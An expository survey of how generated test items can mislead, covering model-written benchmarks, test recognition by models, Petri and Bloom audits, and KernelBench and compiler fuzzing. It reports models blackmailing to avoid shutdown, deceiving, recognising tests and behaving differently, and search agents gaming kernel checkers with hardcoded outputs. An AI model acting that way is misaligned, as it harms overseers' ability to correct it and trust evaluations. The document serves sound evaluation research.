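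The experiment is also small, with four tasks and four seeds per task in each set, or 16 runs per model. The grader checks about 1,900 criteria in those runs, but an early mistake can make many later criteria fail. If we treat the 16 runs as the independent results, Hoeffding's inequality gives each score a margin of error of 34 points. Comparing the same four tasks in both sets should narrow that margin, but a leak that adds only a few points would probably go unnoticed.

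## Test items written by language models

A language model can write test items that would be hard to produce with a template or a program, such as a realistic software project or an office scenario in which an AI agent has the chance to blackmail an executive. Anyone can read a program's code to see what it leaves out, but a language model's habits show only in what it writes, and the model under test may have the same habits.

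### From a prompt to a test item

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build a test of code completion, where a model has to fill a gap given the code before and after it. The researchers first studied records from over a billion uses of code-completion tools and picked six kinds of task that often cause trouble. They then covered each kind in six programming languages.

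1. The researchers wrote a prompt for each of the 36 combinations. The one for library functions in C++ lists 13 areas to choose from, such as text processing and threading, and asks for an item that depends on at least two details of the surrounding code. It also asks for a correct solution and a set of hidden tests.
2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each produced 19 items per prompt, or 684 candidate items per writer. A setting called temperature made their word choices partly random, so the same prompt led to different items.
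3. A program checked and ran the 2,052 candidates, and 89 failed. Another check removed 41 that closely resembled existing benchmark items. Human reviewers rejected 122 more, most often because the code was too simple or too perfect to look like real work. That left 1,800.
4. To grade a model, a program puts the model's completion in the gap and runs the hidden tests.

Nobody can calculate how often GPT-4o will choose threading from the list of 13 areas, so the only way to learn the generator distribution is to produce many items and count. For the apples program, by contrast, we could calculate that one pair of numbers comes up once in 98 draws.

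The distribution of test items also depends on which model writes them. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several models write political questions from the same instructions. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Replacing the model that writes the items with a newer one can therefore change a test even if the prompt stays the same.

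DevBench could check each solution by running it, but for many questions in ordinary language, the only answer key is what the writer believes the answer to be.

### Favouritism toward the writer's family

A test written by GPT-4o might favour other OpenAI models. To check for this kind of bias, Kumarappan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether a model solves an item. It controls for the model's overall strength, the family of the model that wrote the item, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the solution. It also includes a term for whether the solver and the writer come from the same company. The coefficient on this term would be positive if models did unusually well on items written by their own company's models.

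The term was small and not statistically significant. The researchers also ranked the nine tested models separately on each writer's items, and the correlation between any two rankings was at least 0.91. This is good evidence against strong favouritism, but it does not rule out a modest amount, since two rankings would still have a correlation of 0.93 even if eight of the nine models swapped places with a neighbour.

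Two other studies did find that models score better on tests they wrote themselves. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take their own and one another's tests. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the study divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven on the same test. This relative score was on average 0.103 higher on the models' own mathematics tests than on the human-written MATH benchmark, and the difference in language understanding was 0.058. If the average accuracy is 60%, an advantage of 0.103 is about 6 percentage points.

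Some of the models had apparently trained on the human-written benchmarks. This distorts the comparison for individual models but not the average, because the seven relative scores on any one test always average 1.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause, and wrong answers in the answer key mattered most. When they kept the human-written mathematics questions and replaced only the key with the model's own answers, the model's advantage was 0.092. A model's choice of questions gave it an advantage of 0.025, and its style of wording 0.021. These add up to more than 0.103, so the effects must overlap.

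Suppose a language model writes a test and its answer key, gets 10% of the key wrong, and repeats the same mistakes when it takes the test. It scores 100%. A perfect solver scores 90%, and a model that is as accurate as the first but makes its mistakes on different questions scores 80%.

Several features of DevBench may explain why it showed no clear favouritism. Running the code removes many wrong answers, and human reviewers discarded weak items. The models that wrote the items were also older than the ones under test, so no model was tested on items it had written.

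In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote 200 short texts each in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, and all three translated the texts into English. The model that wrote each test then graded the translations. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
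| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on the test that it wrote and graded. Xu and colleagues then had an independent program grade the translations, to separate the effect of writing the test from that of grading it. With this program grading, Claude ranked 0.09 places higher on its own test than on the others' tests, down from 0.55. Gemini's advantage fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and GPT-4.1's from 0.29 to 0.24. Much of the bias came from the grading, though for GPT-4.1 most of it came from the texts it wrote. The researchers chose languages that models handle poorly, because all three translate common languages almost perfectly, which makes any bias hard to measure.

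Any writer that must provide an answer key has a reason to stay with questions it can answer, so its weaknesses can become gaps in the test. When Xu and colleagues had the models supply a translation with each text, the texts became easier to translate. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model avoids texts it cannot translate well. Part of Gemini's large drop may have another cause, since many of its texts in these languages broke down into repeated phrases, and having to translate them may have prevented this.

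Using several models to write the tests helps. Yuan and colleagues had their seven models pool topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers, then gave more weight to the tests that agreed best with the combined result. This raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. However, using several models cannot fill gaps common to all of them, and Kumarappan and colleagues caution that modern code models share much of their training data.

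### How varied the items are

If a writer keeps returning to the same few ideas, a test of 1,000 items measures less than it appears to.

Language models seem to vary their style much less than their subject matter. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. Its main measure, the Vendi score, roughly counts the clearly different texts in a collection, so identical essays would score 1. For meaning, the human essays scored 89.0 and the models' essays 83.8. For style, the scores were 3.3 and 1.57. Results for essays may not carry over to test questions.

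Test items written by language models also seem less varied than those written by people, though studies have mostly measured vocabulary. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024), people and a language model wrote questions about Indonesian and Sundanese culture. The people's questions contained 8,596 different words or word parts, and the model's contained 6,677. Given the topic of crackers, people asked about a particular local kind, while the model asked what crackers are usually made of. In the translation study, all three models used a narrower vocabulary than the human-written texts. By a strict count of repeated phrases, 22.3% of Gemini's texts had broken down into repetition, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

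DevBench's items look varied by comparison. The average similarity between items from the same prompt was 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure compares the words in the code, so two items that pose the same problem with different variable names can count as very different. The study also has no human-written items as a baseline.

Model-written questions can still work well for people. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues gave students an exam written by GPT-4o. The questions were suitably difficult and separated strong students from weak ones well. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor mixed ChatGPT's questions with human-written ones. ChatGPT's questions stayed closer to the textbook, and students got 74% of them right, compared with 83% of the human-written ones. Neither result shows how well such questions test another language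 model, because the students did not learn the subject from the training data of the model that wrote the questions.

### Telling a test from real use

A narrow style can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from ordinary use. Each record's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

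The researchers summarize the results as the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked directly and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The collection also includes tests built from human work, such as SWE-bench, so the study shows that models recognize tests in general, whoever wrote them. The model that gave the replies also mattered, since every judge found real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 more lifelike than those with any other model.

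### Petri and Bloom

Whether a model can recognize a test matters most when the test measures how the model tends to behave, such as whether it will deceive a user. Researchers have used language models to write such tests since at least 2022, when Perez, Ringer and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Newer tools generate whole conversations.

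In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a person writes a short brief for a scenario. A language model called the auditor uses the brief to hold a conversation with the model under test. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tool calls, such as the contents of a file. Another model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other behaviours.

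Petri's invented scenarios are easy to spot. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model pairs of records, one from a Petri test and one from real programming work, and asked which was real. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time, but it did so in only 4.6% of pairs. That share rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code.

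The real records in that comparison came from one researcher's own work, which was less dramatic than a typical Petri scenario, so the judge may have identified the tests partly by how dramatic they looked. A scenario's plot can also make it unconvincing. When the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never took the test for real, even with the added material. A more detailed brief raised the rate to 15.0%, and the brief and material together raised it to 19.3%. The judge also found real conversations with harmful requests less believable than ordinary ones, so a model can mistake real misuse for a test.

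Bloom, also from Anthropic, tests one behaviour at a time. A user describes the behaviour, one model decides what to look for and invents scenarios, a second plays them out with the model under test, and a third scores the results. Running the same settings file twice gives different scenarios. One setting controls how varied the scenarios are. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten original ideas with four variations on each, so it is closer to ten independent items than to 50.

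Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models with secret instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. The results also depended heavily on which model played out the scenarios. For a model told to grow more and more cheerful, the gap between the odd and ordinary versions was about 6 points on a 10-point scale with most models in that role, but only 1 point with GPT-5. A low score for bad behaviour can therefore mean that the generator was poor at provoking it.

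### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

The clearest evidence of generator overfitting in safety testing comes from Anthropic's training. In 2025 the company found that Claude 4 models, like those of other developers, sometimes blackmailed people in fictional office scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of these scenarios.

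But the prompts were variations on a few hand-built plots, so the results measure the model's behaviour in those plots precisely but are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in others. The system card also notes that Sonnet 4.5 often considered whether it was being tested, and that Anthropic's safety training had expanded to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those in its tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes that training in more detail. Anthropic had used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on them. To study the effect, the researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, extra training on such scenarios. The table shows how often it then misbehaved,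 averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Examples that also give ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on model-written scenarios that resembled the tests but did not copy them nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests, but did not reduce it in automated audits that used other scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

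They then tried a different kind of data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Just 3 million tokens of this matched the best result in the table, and the model also did better in the audits. The audits could therefore detect an improvement, so insensitive audits are a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement after test-like training. The released models fit this pattern. In situations very different from its training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

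Anthropic had other evidence besides the blackmail scenarios when it released Sonnet 4.5. Another model monitored about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions while staff used it for programming, and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. This was real use, but ordinary programming offers few occasions for blackmail. The company also ran audits that used models from three developers as auditors and judges, to reduce any bias from Claude models grading Claude. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model in these audits, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

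Two outside organizations tested early versions of Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. But the institute built its tests on Anthropic's auditing tool and blackmail scenario, so they did not come from a fully independent generator. The nonprofit Apollo Research used its own tests and saw no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. However, in 58% of the records, the model clearly stated that the situation was a test, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo said it couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rate.

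Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 from the expanded set of scenarios. In the model's system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, that the model often said it was being tested, and that the company didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

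### Whether recognition makes models behave better

Models often recognize that a scenario is a test, and OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The size and even the direction of the effect seem to depend on the model, so tests may not always overstate how well models behave in real use.

In Anthropic's audits of Sonnet 4.5, a filter that rejected unrealistic messages from the auditor cut signs of test awareness by about 25% and raised misbehaviour by about 5%. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* cites the system cards of newer Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8, for a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) combines such a filter with rewritten briefs. Together, these cut test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but most of the tested models misbehaved about as often as before. Kissane and colleagues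 found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on programming tasks when scenarios were more lifelike.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that some models from other developers show less concerning behaviour when they are less aware of being tested. One possible reason is that a model may play along with a scenario it takes for fiction, since nobody would get hurt. An artificial scenario would then make the model's behaviour look worse than it is.

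Making scenarios more realistic can also make the temptations in them harder to notice. In Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes. Anthropic's researchers read the records and found that the temptations now came later and amid more routine material, so some models missed them. Measured misbehaviour could therefore drop without any improvement in how the models behave when they notice a temptation.

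Agreement between model-based checks may not be conclusive. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. A newer add-on to Petri, which Anthropic calls Dish, runs tests with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. This should remove many artificial details from the setting, but an improbable plot can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

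## Field cases: research agents, GPU code and compilers optimized against a generator

Researchers ran most of the experiments so far to study generators or tests. In the cases here, people wanted better learning algorithms, faster code for graphics processors or compilers with fewer bugs, and they used generated tests to check their progress. The optimizer may be an AI system that tries hundreds of versions of a program or a community of programmers who spend years fixing the bugs that the tests reveal.

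### Research tasks from seven settings

An algorithm discovery agent is an AI system that does machine learning research. It might write a new loss function (the measure of error that a network learns to reduce), train networks with it, look at the results and revise it. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, present DiscoGen, which generates tasks for such agents from seven settings:

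- the area of machine learning, such as image classification
- the parts of the algorithm that the agent must write
- the development datasets, on which the agent can run experiments
- the hidden datasets, which decide the score
- the backend, a variant of the surrounding code
- the goal, which is the best performance, the least energy or the least time
- the starting point, which is either empty files or a working standard version

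In one DiscoGen task, the agent writes the loss function and the network for a reinforcement learning method. It can test its ideas on two environments, Ant and Freeway, and DiscoGen then scores the finished method on two others, Pusher and Craftax. DiscoGen creates the hidden part of the task only after the agent finishes, and it restores any file the agent was not supposed to change. Goldie and colleagues criticize older benchmarks for scoring agents on the datasets the agents used during development, because a method that suits only those datasets then looks like a general discovery.

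For an area with m parts, d datasets and b backends, the number of possible tasks is

N = 2 × 3 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 2 and the 3 are the numbers of starting points and goals. Each of the m parts is either open to the agent or fixed, and at least one must be open, which gives 2^m − 1 choices. Each of the d datasets can be for development, hidden or unused, which gives 3^d choices. The formula subtracts the 2^d choices with no development dataset and the 2^d with no hidden one. This subtracts the case where all datasets are unused twice, so the formula adds 1 back. Image classification has four parts, nine datasets and one backend, so N = 6 × 15 × 18,660 = 1,679,400.

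The 14 areas contain about 99 billion tasks in total, but these tasks reuse fewer than 100 datasets. One area, reinforcement learning with several agents, accounts for 98% of the total because it has 17 datasets and each additional dataset nearly triples the count. A developer who sampled evenly from all the tasks would train almost entirely on that area, so Goldie and colleagues recommend picking an area first and then a task within it.

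### How the discovered algorithms did on hidden datasets

Goldie and colleagues tested three open language models as agents on hand-picked DiscoGen tasks. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare the agents' algorithms with standard ones. A 100-point lead means the higher-rated side should win about 64% of comparisons.

| | Development datasets | Hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | 1129 | 1144 |
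| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

Elo ratings are relative, so only the gaps within a column are meaningful. DeepSeek's algorithms were 98 points behind the standard ones on the development datasets and 146 behind on the hidden ones, which lowers their expected share of wins from 36% to 30%. Devstral's deficit also grew, from 181 to 216 points, but GPT-OSS's shrank from 237 to 213. The researchers see signs of overfitting to the development datasets, but the evidence is weak because each rating has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

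The three models produced a working algorithm in only 52% to 66% of attempts. Many failures were syntax errors, but often the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of its development data, so the code broke on data of another size.

Goldie and colleagues studied overfitting to a small set of generated tasks, rather than to the datasets of one task. They had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revise the agent's instructions 30 times, each time after seeing results from a DiscoGen task. Depending on the version of the experiment, the 30 revisions used 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers then tested the final instructions on areas used in the tuning and on areas they had kept out of it.

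| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar areas, development datasets | Familiar areas, hidden datasets | New areas, hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Going from 1 task to 30 raised ratings on hidden datasets by 102 points in familiar areas and 41 in new ones, though in the new areas the 95% confidence intervals of the 1-task and 30-task ratings overlap. So some of the benefit probably carries over to new areas, but less than half. The new areas also share DiscoGen's file layout and scoring, so they are a milder test than a second generator would be.

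Someone who looked only at the development datasets would have chosen the instructions tuned on five tasks, which ranked third of four on the hidden datasets. The tester in the earlier example made a similar mistake in choosing the worse of two systems.

### Random inputs as a test of GPU code

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor (GPU). KernelBench tests whether language models can write fast kernels. Each task comes with a working reference program, and the model has to write a faster one that does the same thing. A checker fills input tables of fixed sizes with random numbers, runs both programs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree to within 0.01. The generator is the source of those numbers, by default a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

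A few random input tables will expose most honest mistakes, but they are a weaker check on a search that tries hundreds of programs and keeps the fastest one that passes. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes such a search, in which an agent made up to 300 attempts per task and built on its earlier ones. METR first reviewed 250 KernelBench tasks and removed 45, mostly because their outputs varied too little or were too small to check properly.

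In some tasks, every output lay within 0.01 of zero. Given the tolerance, a program that returns nothing but zeros would pass.

In other tasks, the output hardly depended on which random numbers the checker drew. Suppose the task is to compute the average squared difference between two lists of a million random numbers. The answer is 2, give or take about 0.003, so a program that returns 2 without reading its input passes more than 99.9% of the time, even with new seeds. METR repaired some of these tasks by also randomizing the standard deviation of the inputs. If the standard deviation doubles, the correct answer becomes 8, and a program that always returns 2 fails.

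In a third group of tasks, the correct output was the same for every input. The softmax operation turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1, so the average share is always 1/n. A program that returns 1/n is correct on every input, so it hasn't overfitted to the random numbers, but the task doesn't test whether the model can write a fast softmax.

### A program that ran 123 times faster

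Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) document a case of this last kind in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their search system, built at Sakana AI, has several language models propose eight programs per round. Other models screen the proposals, a GPU runs the best four, and fast correct programs become examples for later rounds. On 200 KernelBench tasks, the system's programs ran on average 3.13 times as fast as the reference, but 1.49 times as fast when tasks the researchers judged flawed were excluded.

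One flawed task begins with a convolution, an expensive operation that slides a small grid of weights over the input. The next steps average the result to a single number at each position and apply softmax to that number. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the input has no effect on the final output. The search produced a program that hardcodes the 1 and runs 123.6 times as fast as the reference. It still contains the convolution code but never uses the result, so the compiler presumably removes that code.

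Lange and colleagues call this cheating, although the output is correct. The word fits their other example even less well. That task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by an ordinary one. The reference program builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included. The new program just scales each row of the ordinary matrix, as a good engineer would, and runs 51 times as fast.

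The researchers' filter removed just under half of the 200 tasks, most of them only because a language model judged the reference program inefficient. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 is good evidence that the original average was a misleading measure of skill. But the filter removed real improvements on poor references along with useless speedups, so the drop doesn't show what share of the gain would disappear on other inputs.

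Lange and colleagues tested that more directly by optimizing programs for one input size and timing them on others. The programs for two simple operations lost some of their advantage at new sizes, while those for a block of the image-recognition network ResNet kept theirs. A company that always uses the same size loses nothing by specialization, and METR notes that fixed sizes are realistic for some uses. Whether specialization counts as overfitting therefore depends on which input sizes the program is meant to handle.

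### Changes to the kernel tests

Lange and colleagues' replacement test, robust-kbench, checks each program with several input sizes and several sets of starting values. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes repairs to the original benchmark. The maintainers rearranged tasks in which one step cancelled another, including some that applied softmax after an average. They also added an option to draw inputs from a mixture of distributions, some skewed or prone to extreme values, but the normal distribution is still the default.

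The lab also checks whether a program runs faster than the hardware allows, a test that does not depend on the inputs. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in the standard way takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, can do at most 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A program that finishes sooner must have skipped work. This check catches only extreme cases, since a program can skip some of the work and still take longer than that.

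Some tricks would have worked even with better inputs. METR removed one result that was far too fast, apparently because the program had requested memory that still held the reference program's answer. The Stanford lab lists this as a common trick, warns that new ones appear as it blocks old ones, and recommends that a person read any high-scoring program. Manifund's *KernelBench* page describes a separate project with the same name, whose developer audits every result before listing it and has disqualified several apparent wins.

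### Compilers tested with random programs

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, have a much longer history with generated tests. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which writes random C programs. Each program prints one number that summarizes its calculations. The tester translates the program with several compilers and runs the results. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct number.

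In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Developers fixed most of these and gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority.

Here, human developers do the optimizing by fixing the bugs that Csmith finds, and each fix improves the compiler on Csmith's programs. The share of these programs that crashed LLVM fell roughly 2,000-fold, from 4.6% in version 1.9 to 0.0022% in version 2.8. Csmith's bug reports were only one reason for the drop, but Csmith both found many of the bugs and generated the programs used to measure progress. Yang and colleagues say the crash rate is easy to game, because they could raise it as much as they liked by making Csmith generate more code that triggers a known bug.

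The fixes helped other users too. In at least eight cases, someone else independently reported a wrong-output bug that Csmith had already found. There is no sign that the compilers got worse on other programs, whereas the language model trained on ordinary matrices got worse on patterned ones. But Csmith left many kinds of program untested. Its programs contained no text strings, decimal numbers or functions that call themselves, and its designers had adjusted 80 probabilities by hand until the programs looked right to them.

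### When a generator stops finding bugs

According to Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, every generator used on a compiler for long enough eventually finds very few new bugs. Csmith had apparently reached this point with the then-current versions of GCC and LLVM, yet other methods went on to find large numbers of bugs in them. The researchers conclude that a generator finds so few new bugs at this point because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler where bugs remain.

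The test generator YARPGen found 83 bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler over two years. Some of these were probably in code that developers wrote after the main Csmith campaign, so the counts don't measure how many bugs Csmith had missed. Broader language coverage doesn't explain YARPGen's success, because its standard version generates no loops, function calls or pointer arithmetic, all of which Csmith can produce.

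Csmith and YARPGen differ in how they keep their programs valid. C doesn't define the result of a signed integer sum that exceeds the largest value allowed, so compilers may legitimately disagree about it. Csmith avoids this by putting risky arithmetic inside functions that check the numbers first. Livinskii and colleagues believe that these checks hide the simple patterns that a compiler tries to optimize. YARPGen keeps track of every value as it writes the program and replaces any operation that would have an undefined result, for example by changing an addition to a subtraction. Csmith's blind spot thus came from its validity check, as the missing chairs did in the computer vision test.

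YARPGen also varies its distribution to avoid what its designers call the "every test case is different, but they all look the same" problem. It redraws 23 of its parameters for each program, so one type may account for 85% of the variables in one program and 3% in the next. In some stretches of code it uses only a few related operators, and it reuses earlier constants and expressions, because many optimizations target repetition.

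Varying the operator probabilities between programs helps because it makes long runs of one kind of operator more likely. Suppose a bug appears only when five operators in a row are bitwise (acting on individual binary digits). If the generator picks bitwise operators 25% of the time in every program, the chance is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If it picks them 5% of the time in half the programs and 45% of the time in the other half, the average is still 25%, but the chance rises to (0.05⁵ + 0.45⁵)/2, or about 1 in 108.

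Livinskii and colleagues tested these methods on nine LLVM crash bugs, running YARPGen for 72 hours with them and 72 hours without. Four bugs appeared only with the methods on, and none appeared only with them off. Two of the four appeared just once, which could be luck. The choice of bugs also favours the methods. YARPGen had originally found all nine, presumably with the methods on, so a bug it could reach only with them off would probably not be on the list.

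The compilers' own counts of how often each optimization ran are more mixed. With the methods on, 67 of 105 counts rose for GCC and 27 fell. For LLVM, 94 of 222 rose and 108 fell. Steering a generator toward some parts of a compiler therefore steers it away from others, and the researchers suggest switching the methods off for some runs. A later version of YARPGen targeted loops, which the standard version had left out. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr report in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* that it found 122 bugs in compilers for C++ and related languages.

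Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but it would have been a poor warning of any of this. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own tests raised coverage of the compiler only from 75.13% to 75.58%, although Csmith had found dozens of bugs that those tests had missed.

### Which cases become known

The gaps in KernelBench and Csmith were unintentional, so these cases are good evidence that optimization against a generator runs into the generator's gaps in ordinary work. They don't show how often this happens. METR's figure of 45 out of 250 is the share of tasks with weak checks or similar flaws, and nobody has counted how many programs exploited those flaws.

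The known cases are the conspicuous ones. Reviewers are likely to check a 123-fold speedup, but a 10% gain from a similar trick could easily pass for good work. Other people exposed Csmith's gaps by building different tools, and Anthropic similarly exposed the limits of its training on model-written scenarios by running audits with other scenarios.

A generator may also find no bugs because there are none to find. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing a development version of CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have been mathematically proved correct, and found no wrong translations. The wrong translations they had found in earlier versions came from parts the proof did not cover.

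## Tests that tell skill from fit to the generator

A tester can run six checks to find out why a model scores well on generated items. The easiest to run needs only a new seed and detects only memorized items. The one that takes the most work needs human-written items or cases from real use, and it can detect gaps that several generators share.

### New seeds and unusual settings

The studies of regenerated benchmark questions relied on the new-seed check. A drop in the score suggests that the model memorized the old items, unless those were easier. If the score doesn't drop, the model may still be using shortcuts. The check is useless if the generator can produce so few items that a "new" one is probably a repeat, as with CLadder's backdoor questions.

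A tester can also set the generator's parameters outside the range used in training. Deveci and colleagues did this after training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on ArgGYM's problems about conflicting arguments. The problems have 15 levels, and the model trained on a selection of tasks from levels 1 to 12.

| Test | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, all levels | 20.4% | 53.3% | +32.9 points |
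| Untrained combinations of task and level, levels 1–12 | 15.5% | 45.2% | +29.6 points |
| Levels 13–15 | 6.2% | 38.4% | +32.2 points |

The model improved as much on levels beyond its training range as on those within it, so it had not merely fitted the settings it practised on. But the same code generates every level, so a shortcut that works at level 5 may well work at level 14. In the apples test, for example, always subtracting the smaller number works just as well when the numbers are in the millions.

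A drop in accuracy on larger items is harder to interpret, because larger items are harder even for a system that uses the right method. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, and the researchers concluded that the models had no general problem-solving ability for such tasks.

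Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that long answers can fail for reasons other than poor reasoning. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time will produce a flawless 10,000-token answer only 37% of the time, and listing the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about that many tokens. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models may have memorized.

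Length is a weaker explanation for failure at eight disks, where the 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens and the same model would get them all right 77% of the time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks. The total number of moves was the same, though, so small error rates could still add up. A better test would make the problem larger while keeping the answer short.

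### Deleted information and simple models

Another check is to delete information that the answer depends on. If the model still answers correctly, it must be using something else. As the CLadder deletions showed, the right baseline is the accuracy of the best possible guess from the remaining information, which can be well above 50%.

A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. The system that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger fails when one number is missing, so it appears to have understood the problem. Blanking out the verb would expose it, because the system would still match the answer key every time even though nobody could tell whether Maya gave apples away or received them. The tester therefore has to know which parts of the problem are relevant and delete each one separately.

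In the baseline check, the tester trains a simple model on the generator's output. If the simple model scores well, a system can do well on the test without the intended skill. This doesn't show that the model being examined lacks the skill. The simple model may also have learned a partly valid method, such as comparing two probabilities in CLadder.

A simple model's bad score rules out only the shortcuts that model could have learned. Clarke and colleagues trained a second random forest on CLadder, giving it the probabilities and a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. It scored 63% on questions about the overall chance of an outcome, where their first forest scored 94%. A tester who tried only the second forest would have thought those questions fairly safe from shortcuts.

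In *Reasoning Core*, a collection of 50 generators, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) recommend running such baselines while building a generator. If word choice, question length or formatting predicts the answer well above chance, they advise rebalancing the items or dropping that variant.

### A second generator and human-made cases

A second generator, written independently, can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Many shortcuts depend on incidental features of one program, and another author is unlikely to repeat them all. If the score is about the same on the second generator, shortcuts specific to the first can explain little of it. Both authors may still leave the same gap, for example if neither includes fractions in word problems about apples.

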